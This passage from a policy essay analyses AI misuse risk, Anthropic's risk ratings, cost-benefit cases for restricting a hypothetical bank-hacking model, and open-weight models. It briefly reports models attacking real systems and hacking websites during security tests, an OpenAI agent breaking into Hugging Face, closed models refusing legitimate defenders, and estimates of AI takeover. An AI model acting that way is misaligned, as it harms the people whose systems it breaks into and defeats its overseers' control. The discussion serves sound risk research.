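Developers' records are the best source on how many people try to misuse models. In a September report on threats, Anthropic (2026) described misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos-class models.

This could mean that restricted access and strong safeguards kept criminals away from the most capable models, or that the people who misused those models were better at hiding it. The company chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they can't be used to estimate how often misuse occurs.

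An accident at Anthropic provides some evidence about how often misuse occurs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters against biological misuse failed to run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later used an AI model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 62 conversations, not counting those from Anthropic's own teams and from deliberate safety testing. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

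Finding no one who wants help with biological weapons among 50,000 contractors shows that such people are rare among contractors, provided that the search worked, but not that they are rare enough for public access to be safe. If 1 in 100,000 people would seek such help, a search of 50,000 contractors would have a 61% chance of finding none, yet 100 million public users would include about 1,000.

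### "Very low" and "low"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low", but it had not considered the contractors' platforms. In August the company corrected that rating to "low" because of the gap in the filters, and said that the discovery made it more likely that there were other unknown problems of the same kind.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, also raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This category covers harm that AI models do without being told to, rather than misuse, but the change shows how the company chooses its ratings. Anthropic made the change after a series of incidents in which models attacked real systems during security tests. It said that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating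 to allow for uncertainty. Senior staff had disagreed about the change, according to a review that the company had Claude write.

Raising a risk rating after unexpected incidents is sensible, but if the rating is given in words, readers can't tell how much the estimated probability rose. It could have gone from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Even colleagues can mean very different things by the same phrase. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked the others what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

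Probabilities expressed in words are also hard to combine. Anthropic concludes that severe, widespread misalignment that it has failed to notice is "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that, starting from even odds, each of the first two alone would lower the probability to 20%, and each of the other two alone would lower it to 40%. If the four lines of evidence are independent, they lower the probability to about 3%. If they all rely on the same observations, it stays near 20%. Readers could take "very unlikely" to mean either.

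The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the evidence is strong enough. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably reveal a seriously misbehaving model. But the company discovered only through a review, prompted by events at OpenAI, that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access and had hacked real websites in three cases. Thezvi still agrees with the overall rating of "low", partly because there is so much uncertainty.

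Outside reviewers can catch some weak ratings. In February Anthropic also rated the risk from AI that automates research "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* states that the original report's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded METR, and recommends surveying more staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, shows that two organisations can agree that a risk is low and still disagree about whether a threshold has been met. It agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

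For the bank model, there would be no risk rating to debate. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offensive hacking has no chapter or formal rating in Anthropic's report, although it influenced more of that report than any other subject.

AI companies could define their words for risk as ranges of probability, as climate scientists do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10%. AI companies would need a finer scale, because hardly anyone would accept a 10% chance of a catastrophe. If "low" meant between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, readers could at least compare it with a risk threshold.

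### Changing two inputs by a factor of ten

A very uncertain estimate can still settle a decision if every plausible value falls on the same side of the limit. Anterola and colleagues' figure for public access is $67.9 billion a year, against a limit of $1 billion. If the true cost of cybercrime were a tenth of what they assume, the figure would be $6.8 billion, still over the limit. If the number of extra attempts were also a tenth of what they assume, the figure would fall to $0.7 billion, under the limit. Their figure for trusted access, $320 million, is under the limit, but a tenfold increase in either input alone would raise it to $3.2 billion.

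The decision is closer for the bank model. The staff's best guess is a 0.1% chance of a $50 billion attack, and a restriction costing $200 million would halve that risk. The table shows how much expected harm the restriction would prevent as the probability and the damage each vary from ten times lower to ten times higher.

| Chance of the attack | $5 billion of damage | $50 billion | $500 billion |
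|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.25 million | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| 0.1% | $2.5 million | $25 million | $250 million |
| 1% | $25 million | $250 million | $2.5 billion |

The restriction is worth its cost in only three of the nine cases, and the best guess is not one of them. But if all nine cases are equally likely, the restriction prevents an average of $342 million in expected harm, so the company should restrict the model. About 80% of that average comes from the case in the bottom right corner.

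If the staff are more confident, and give each best guess an 80% chance and each extreme value a 10% chance, the average falls to $82 million and the company should release the model. So the decision depends on how often the staff's estimates are wrong by a factor of ten. They could find out by forecasting smaller and more frequent events, such as how many accounts they will ban for attempted fraud next month, recording the forecasts, and comparing them with what happens.

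## How much harm does a restriction prevent, and what does it cost?

The calculations for the imaginary bank model are based on the assumptions that a restriction removes half the risk and costs $200 million. Changing either assumption can reverse the decision as easily as changing the probability of an attack. The share of the risk removed depends on what criminals could use instead and what defenders do while access is restricted. The cost depends on who goes without the model and how good their alternatives are.

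### What a release adds

Some criminals who can't get the bank model will rob banks anyway. A restriction can prevent only the marginal risk, the part that the release would add. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about open-weight models, but their six steps suit any release:

1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
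2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

Suppose gangs already steal $500 million a year through flaws in banking software, and trials suggest that the model would let them steal twice as much. Releasing it would add $500 million a year in thefts if banks did nothing in response, but only $250 million if they used the same model to close off half of the new opportunities. Stopping at step 4 would then overstate the marginal risk by a factor of two.

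Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse each covered only some of these steps, which helped explain why researchers disagreed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the tools people already have.

Developers who make a comparison choose different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice of baseline can affect the result more than anything the testers measure. Suppose the yearly chance of a $50 billion bank attack is 0.02% in a world without AI, 0.07% with the models that were public a year ago, 0.11% with the models that rivals offer today, and 0.12% once the bank model is public too.

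| Baseline | Added chance per year | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.10 percentage points | $50 million |
| Last year's public models | 0.05 points | $25 million |
| Today's rival models | 0.01 points | $5 million |

A company could honestly report any of these figures, but the public learns very little from a marginal risk if the company doesn't name the baseline. The last row is the right one for deciding whether withholding this particular model would do any good, while the first is more useful to a legislator who wants to know how AI has affected the safety of banks.

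### Small increases that compound

If a company compares each release only with the one before, the total risk can grow substantially without anyone agreeing to it. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk of the last, and the company considers that increase acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰). A 0.1% yearly chance of a $50 billion attack would become 0.26%, raising the expected yearly harm from $50 million to $130 million. After twenty releases, the risk is about 6.7 times the original.

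*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make overall risk grow exponentially. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They add that it is worse when companies benchmark themselves against each other, because all their baselines then rise together.

European transport regulators avoid the problem with a rule known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. They would reject a train 10% more dangerous than its predecessor. Applied to AI, the rule would require safeguards to improve at least as fast as dangerous capabilities, which is demanding but not absurd. A looser alternative is to fix the baseline at some date and cap the total risk, much as American nuclear regulators do for changes to existing plants. If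 each release were 10% riskier than the last, a cap of 1.5 times the original risk would allow the first four releases and block the fifth.

A cap works badly if only one company observes it. Suppose five companies have equally capable bank models, and any one of them would raise the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points. Once four are public, the fifth adds almost no risk, so withholding it would deprive honest users of some benefit while protecting hardly anyone. Each company can make this argument about the other four, and all of them may be right, but together they have still added $50 million a year of expected harm. Comparing itself with rivals therefore helps a company predict the effect of its own decision, but it is a poor way for the industry to decide how much risk to impose on everyone else.

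### When a rival has released a similar model

The largest developers have nevertheless written such comparisons into their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. Version 3.0 of its framework let the company justify a release by how little risk it added relative to competitors, but did not specify a method, which is partly why Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for risk tolerance. Anthropic can use a similar argument in its risk reports.

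There is a good case for these clauses. If a thief can get the same help from another company in five minutes, a filter that blocks 5% of honest requests is mostly a nuisance. Anthropic used this reasoning to defend Fable 5 in June, because weaker public models could find the same flaws.

But the company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether the rival's model is similar enough. The developers of two models with the same test scores may differ a good deal in how quickly they ban criminals. Two companies with such clauses could also take turns lowering their standards, each citing the other's latest reduction. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows that process, and its public announcement would at least let outsiders see it. Outsiders would get no such notice from a company that quietly weighed competitors' models as part of a "holistic" judgement.

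### How long before others catch up

A restriction loses most of its value once criminals can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Open-weight models are the most worrying source, because nobody can screen requests people make on their own machines. Several groups have recently measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of AI models with 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six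 to ten months.

The research group Epoch AI made a later estimate with its own cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160. That is between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

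The gap in general ability seems to be shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the gap grows daily until a better open-weight model is released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

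| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

Two models from April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, may explain part of the difference. AISI counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and open-weight developers had not fully matched them by October. The choice of test also matters. A contributor to *how far behind are open models*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that Kimi K2, from November 2025, was level on METR's measurements with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then about nine months old.

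Raschka's figure probably underestimates how long a company would protect people by withholding a model. The protection starts as soon as the model exists, but he counts from a closed model's public release. He notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute about access irrelevant. By Epoch AI's index this was premature, since Mythos Preview had scored 165 in April and the best open-weight model was still five points lower in October. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored only three points below Mythos Preview, also came out in April, so anyone who could get past OpenAI's safeguards had most of the capability Anthropic was withholding.

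Catch-up time can reverse the decision about the bank model. Suppose the restriction halves the risk while it works, the risk is spread evenly over the year, and an attack would cost $1 trillion. If criminals can't download an equivalent model that year, the restriction breaks even at an attack probability of 0.04%. If they can download one after six and a half months, the break-even probability rises to 0.07%, still below the security staff's estimate of 0.1%. If they can download one after three months, it rises to 0.16%, which is above the estimate, so a year-long restriction is no longer worth its cost.

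The company can keep the break-even probability at 0.04% by lifting the restriction when the equivalent model appears, because the cost then shrinks along with the benefit. A company that announces a restriction should therefore also announce the conditions for lifting it.

### What defenders did with the time

A few months' protection is worth more if defenders use the time. By May, Anthropic and its partners were finding flaws in important software faster than anyone could repair them, and the backlog has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public ledger by November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Some reports were also weak. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data,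 rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

Those numbers leave out much of the repair work, so they don't show that the head start was wasted. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same figures, notes that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly fixes in its own products.

Large organisations seem to have used the time the restriction gave them. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos had found, at a cost of more than $100 million, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws*. The bank would have had to pay much of that even without the restriction, but the restriction let it start repairs before criminals had the same list of flaws.

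The pseudonymous developer pancake maintains radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, as a hobby and almost single-handedly. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), he writes that he applied in October to have Anthropic scan the code. Two weeks later he received 372 reports in one email, each with instructions for reproducing the flaw, and he found no false alarms among them. The project's rules call for fixing and disclosing every known flaw within 24 hours, which would have left him under four minutes for each. By his account, Mozilla needed more than 100 developers and about two months to ship 271 fixes in one version of Firefox.

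Even a finished fix can temporarily help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a fix before most users receive the update, and anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The flaw remains dangerous until people install the update, which can be weeks after a programmer has marked it as fixed.

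Volunteers would probably have benefited more from extra help than from extra time. If a maintainer can repair five flaws a week and a scanner reports fifty, the backlog keeps growing during a longer restriction. A company that wants its restriction to remove a large share of the risk may do better by paying for repairs than by extending the restriction.

### What honest users lose

The $200 million cost is a placeholder and could be far too low. It equals the loss if a million programmers each wasted an extra four minutes a week for 50 weeks, at $60 an hour. If they each lost an hour a week instead, the cost would be $3 billion. The year-long restriction would then break even at a probability of 12% for a $50 billion attack and 0.6% for a $1 trillion attack, so the staff's probability of 1 in 1,000 would no longer justify it in either case.

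How much the programmers lose depends on what they can use instead. If a rival's model is nearly as good, they lose little without this one, and criminals gain little from it. Supporters of release sometimes argue both that a model adds no risk, because its rivals can do the same things, and that withholding it would be a disaster for its users. Both claims can be true only if the model is much better than its rivals at honest work and no better at crime. This is possible, but a company that relies on it should show test results for both honest and criminal uses.

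Partial restrictions can be less of a burden because they leave most uses alone, but much of the remaining burden falls on researchers. Anthropic usually notified Fable 5 users when it passed a flagged question to a weaker model, but at launch it switched models without notice when it suspected "distillation", the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts researchers' dismay. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later. For anyone studying the model, an undisclosed switch is worse than a refusal because they could unknowingly publish measurements of the wrong model.

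The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, also argues that restrictions divert government attention and money from making computer systems harder to attack. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget while tightening control over AI models. This is a fair criticism of the government's priorities, but a weaker argument against restriction itself, because Glasswing used a restricted model for exactly the repairs the think tank wants. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

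### Defenders left outside

A restriction can also leave some defenders worse off than a public release would. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, but JPMorganChase was the only one among the launch partners that Anthropic named in April.

The Federal Reserve helped warn the biggest banks about Mythos Preview but had no access to the model for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Its new chairman, Kevin Warsh, told senators in July that he was still asking for access for the Fed and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. The Bank of England had to press Anthropic to give British banks access, and European regulators complained that they couldn't judge the danger to their banks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*.

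How much this matters depends on whose software a bank runs. A small bank that buys all its software from large suppliers benefits when they scan and repair their products, even if it never hears of the model. An institution with its own unusual systems, as a central bank may have, benefits much less from other people's repairs. Such institutions should be among the first to get access, ahead of many better-known companies.

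But admitting everybody would defeat the purpose of the restriction. Suppose each approved organisation has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting criminals use its access, through a bribed employee or a stolen account. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 0.5% with 50 organisations, 2% with 200, and 33% with 4,000 banks. A leak need not be a disaster, because the company can cut off the account once it notices, but admitting more defenders still makes it harder to keep criminals out.

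Anthropic could ease the restriction's burden on excluded banks without giving every bank the model. A trusted group could scan those banks' software and send them the results, roughly as Anthropic's free scanner now does for open-source projects. Each bank would get a list of its flaws, and criminals could steal only that list from it, not the model.

### The power to choose

Someone has to choose the approved users, and in April Anthropic did. "Private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else," Yoshua Bengio complained to Nolan, asking about the companies and countries that had been left out. He wants an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee such decisions, and he wants international agreements that include China.

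This power can cause problems even if the company doesn't abuse it, and an estimate of lost working hours doesn't include them. A firm with early access can repair its products months before a competitor and advertise the fact. A hospital or a foreign ministry that depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. The company's own staff keep using the withheld model, and if it helps them build the next one, their lead over everyone else grows.

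Letting a government decide transfers the power to restrict access but doesn't remove it. The Stimson Center observes that officials can use the same controls to protect safety or to punish a company they have fallen out with, and the June order against Fable 5 came during such a dispute. The order also gave foreign customers a reason to doubt that American models would stay available. A country that loses access overnight may turn to Chinese models instead, and then neither Anthropic nor Washington can restrict how it uses them.

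A restriction gives its operator less arbitrary power if the criteria for access are public, the operator gives reasons to applicants it rejects, and those applicants can appeal to someone else. Central banks and water companies could qualify by category, without knowing anyone who works for the operator. An expiry date also helps, because the operator then has to justify continuing the restriction, rather than others having to argue for ending it.

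### Altman's position and Anthropic's

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued bluntly for broad access in an October interview with Politico. He said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for "people having the agency" (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'*). He would not give up those gains for a guarantee of no scams, misuse or major hacks, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm. He excluded "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control to AI, from this trade-off. He had already told Fortune that nobody should run a one-in-ten risk of deadly AI this decade.

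Altman also rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, calling this "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Anthropic replied that the rules it had proposed would apply only to the most advanced models. This reply addresses the charge that Anthropic wants heavy regulation of all AI, but not who should be able to use the most advanced models.

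Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April so that defenders could make repairs before such abilities spread, and warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. That reasoning supports giving defenders a head start, but not keeping AI in one company's hands. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public nine weeks later.

The companies have behaved more alike than the interview suggests. Anthropic accepts some misuse by keeping Fable on sale. OpenAI gave its most permissive hacking model only to vetted users and let businesses prepare before it released Astra to the public. Altman also backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to improve its models more slowly.

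Altman and Anthropic disagree partly about facts. Altman expects society to develop "resilience" as bad things happen, which would be reasonable if banks repaired their systems within weeks of the first thefts. Anthropic's April decision makes more sense if repairs take months and criminals can do great damage in the meantime. Evidence from the past eight months supports Altman's view for large companies, but Anthropic's for systems maintained by volunteers. The two companies may also disagree about how well safeguards hold up and how many criminals are waiting to use a better model. They could settle much of that by checking their own usage records.

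Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how much good and how much harm it would remove. Altman's ratio of total good to total harm doesn't measure either amount, even if the ratio is correct. Suppose public access to the bank model would do $100 billion of good and $1 billion of expected harm. Releasing it is plainly better than suppressing it. But suppose the company could limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted users, which would give up $200 million of the good and prevent $500 million of the harm. That restriction would be worthwhile even though the total good is a hundred times the total harm.

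Other differences would remain even if both companies agreed on every number. Altman treats people's agency as valuable in itself. If counting lost agency doubles the cost of restricting the bank model, the break-even probability for a $50 billion attack rises from 0.8% to 1.6%. A critic could answer that customers whose savings disappear also lose some agency, and never chose to take the risk. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, raised a related objection, saying that "a handful of tech oligarchs" should not make the decision for everyone else.

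They might also define "catastrophic" differently. Altman includes major hacks among the things the world should tolerate, and a $50 billion theft would count as "catastrophic" under California's law but would not count as "severe" under OpenAI's policy. More evidence about criminals or software won't show which definition is right, because the disagreement is about how large a loss some people may impose on others for a benefit that most people share.

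## Should models that anyone can download face a stricter limit?

A company that opens a hosted service too early can correct the mistake. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, added a filter, and brought the model back in July. If it had published the model's weights instead, it could not have switched off the copies on other people's machines. A probability of misuse that is tolerable for a hosted model may therefore be too high for one that anyone can download.

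### What the developer gives up

A developer that releases a model's weights can't recall them or stop users from training away the model's refusals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the danger of losing control of AI, pointed out in a filing to the US government that people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. A model that seemed harmless when its developer tested it may therefore become dangerous later.

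Suppose the bank model robs a simulated bank in 0.5% of attempts, and the company's capability threshold is 1%. A year later, somebody finds a technique that triples the success rate to 1.5%, which puts the model over the threshold. If the company hosts the model, it can test the technique and tighten its filters or restrict access, but if the weights are public, it can't stop people from using the technique.

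Licences offer little protection. The Centre for Future Generations notes that Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway. Built-in refusals may help slightly more. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of release policies, assumes that capable attackers will remove the refusals but some casual criminals won't. The effect is probably small, since casual criminals can often download a copy with the refusals already removed.

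The inability to recall a downloadable model matters less when the danger it poses fades. An old model that can hack banks would find few new flaws in software that banks had already scanned with better models. Biological weapons would stay dangerous for longer, because people can't update their immune systems the way a bank updates its software, and a vaccine takes far longer to reach everyone than a patch. This is a reason to be stricter about releasing models with biological abilities than models with hacking abilities.

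### The value of waiting

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the bank model can beat modern banks' defences, and the company will find out for certain in a year. Public access would bring $200 million of benefits a year for two years, after which the model would be obsolete. If the model is dangerous, public access would cause $15 billion of losses a year, so the expected harm is $150 million a year. Publishing the weights now has an expected net benefit of $50 million a year, or $100 million in total, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

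Waiting is still better. The company gains nothing in the first year, but in the second year it publishes only if the model has turned out to be safe, so the expected benefit is 99% of $200 million, or $198 million.

A company doesn't have to wait to launch a hosted service, because it can close the service after a year if the news is bad. For simplicity, the table assumes that a hosted service is as useful as a download.

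| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Wait, then publish if safe | 0 | $198 million | $198 million |
| Host now, continue if safe | $50 million | $198 million | $248 million |

More generally, let b be the yearly benefit, h the yearly harm if the model is dangerous, and p the probability that it is. Publishing now is worth 2b − 2ph, and waiting is worth (1 − p)b. Waiting is better when

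p > b / (2h − b),

which is about 0.67% in this example. Hosting the model now is better than waiting as long as p is below b / h, or 1.33%. The limit for publishing weights is therefore about half the limit for opening a service. If the benefits and the danger both lasted ten years instead of two, it would be about a tenth.

Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value". *Real Option AI* (2025) applies the idea to AI releases by treating them as a series of steps, some harder to reverse than others.

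Waiting to publish is worthwhile only if the company learns something in the meantime. If it tested for a year and then published every model that passed, waiting would be better than publishing now only if the tests caught at least a third of the dangerous models. A hosted service provides good evidence because the company can see what criminals try to do with the model before deciding whether to publish it. Waiting also achieves little once a rival has published an equally capable model.

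### When any of ten developers can publish

Suppose ten developers have each built a model too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty developers, it is 64%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the action, and that person has often misjudged it. The curse also affects hosted services, but their developers can withdraw a model once somebody points out the error.

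One company's restraint would help very little. If one of the ten developers never published, the chance of a wrongful release would fall only from 40% to 37%. To bring it down to 5%, all ten would have to reduce their error rates to about 0.5%. If nobody could publish a model unless at least one other developer also judged it safe, the chance would fall to about 9%.

These figures assume independent errors. If all ten developers relied on the same faulty test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would be 5% however many there were. Real developers share some tests but have different commercial interests and attitudes to risk, so the true figure for ten is probably between 5% and 40%.

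The same arithmetic helps when publishing would be beneficial, because one bold developer can make up for the excessive caution of the other nine. It can be hard to tell whether publishing would be beneficial or harmful. The Centre for Future Generations points out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for biological and similar weapons, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps someone make a weapon, so they can't show whether DeepSeek was careless or Anthropic was overcautious.

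### Greenblatt's estimate

Soon after Anthropic released Opus 4, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if developers published the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, the result would be about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Nearly all of that total comes from a small chance of a pandemic, and most years would have no such deaths.

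Greenblatt assumes that Covid-19 killed about 30 million people and that these models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. His total therefore requires either an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of much deadlier pandemics. That total is roughly in line with the 2025 expert forecast of AI-enabled epidemics if those epidemics would kill about 8 million people on average.

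Greenblatt compares this with a world in which only closed models with good safeguards have the ability. He also assumes that governments don't greatly improve screening of synthetic DNA orders. The figure depends heavily on how many people with at least a little competence would attempt an attack, which he admits is very uncertain. He thinks one well-publicised attempt could inspire others.

If each death is counted as $1 million to $10 million of harm, including wider economic damage, the total would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that harm, the ordinary benefits of open weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to economic output, beyond what hosted versions of the same models would add. Greenblatt doubts the benefits are that large.

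He nevertheless thinks that publishing would probably do more good than harm, because he is much more worried about AI systems taking over. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average across outcomes. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain models and study their internal workings, which could help prevent a takeover. They also let more people see what AI can do and take the danger seriously.

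Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so if Greenblatt's numbers are right, open weights would make up for 100,000 deaths by reducing that risk by 1 part in 16,000. But nobody can measure whether another year of outside research has an effect that large, or even whether it helps. He acknowledges that open weights might also speed up the development of more dangerous models.

One critic replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models and hosting the large ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected it to grow as the tools for working with large models improved. He also accepted that the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed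 models. Giving them that access seems far less harmful than accepting 100,000 expected deaths a year.

Greenblatt advises people who mainly fear an AI takeover not to campaign against publishing these models. He doesn't campaign for publishing them either, and he thinks a company that published them would be taking an aggressive step on everyone else's behalf. He would probably oppose open weights for models that could speed up AI research by 50%, or that could copy themselves and survive without human help. He thinks the case against open weights would be stronger once models could help experts develop new biological weapons.

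### The case for openness

Advocates of open weights mostly cite more ordinary benefits. DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, give users control of their own data, and make them less dependent on one supplier. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Open models also put pressure on prices. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper competitors that customers can adapt and run themselves.

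The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June made dependence on one supplier look like a serious problem. Nobody could have cut off a business running a model on its own machines.

Defenders may also need a model that won't refuse them. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, closed American models refused to help with the response and a Chinese open-weight model helped instead, according to *史无前例的AI 自主攻击* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues from the same incident that closed models aren't inherently safer. The safeguards failed because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, though trusted access could also have fixed this if Hugging Face had been approved beforehand.

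In Commey's baseline calculation, sophisticated attackers who can't get a restricted model take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, while ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so publishing the weights would help a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers.

But publishing would also help nearly all the casual criminals, who would rarely have found a substitute. Commey assumed these rates, and each of the four policies compared, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, is best under some assumptions. The calculation is most useful for showing what a company should measure, especially how quickly each group could get an equivalent model elsewhere.

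There is little direct evidence of how much open-weight AI benefits the economy. The Centre for Future Generations cites a study's projection that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national output in the long run, but that figure covers much more than AI.

A hosted service can provide many of the benefits of open weights, so only the benefits it can't provide count in favour of publishing the weights. Suppose keeping the bank model's weights private would cost honest users $50 million, because most of them are happy with the hosted version, whereas withholding the model completely would cost them $200 million. If keeping the weights private halves the risk of a $50 billion attack, the break-even probability is 0.2%, compared with 0.8% if the cost were $200 million. This is a reason for a stricter limit on open weights even if the developer has nothing to learn by waiting.

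### From monitoring to worries about China

MIRI's 2024 filing was a response to an inquiry by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. In July of that year, the agency recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future, and wanted the government to collect more evidence and be ready to act.

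That position was reasonable when open models were well behind closed ones. MIRI had guessed that the gap was about two years, and it is now only months. MIRI also accepted that outside researchers' need for access was a good argument for publishing the models of the time.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the inquiry in January 2025, and in July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. Since then, much of the American concern has been about China. *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report from the Center for a New American Security, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, worries more that the United States, having bet on the most advanced models, could lose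 ground to cheaper open ones.

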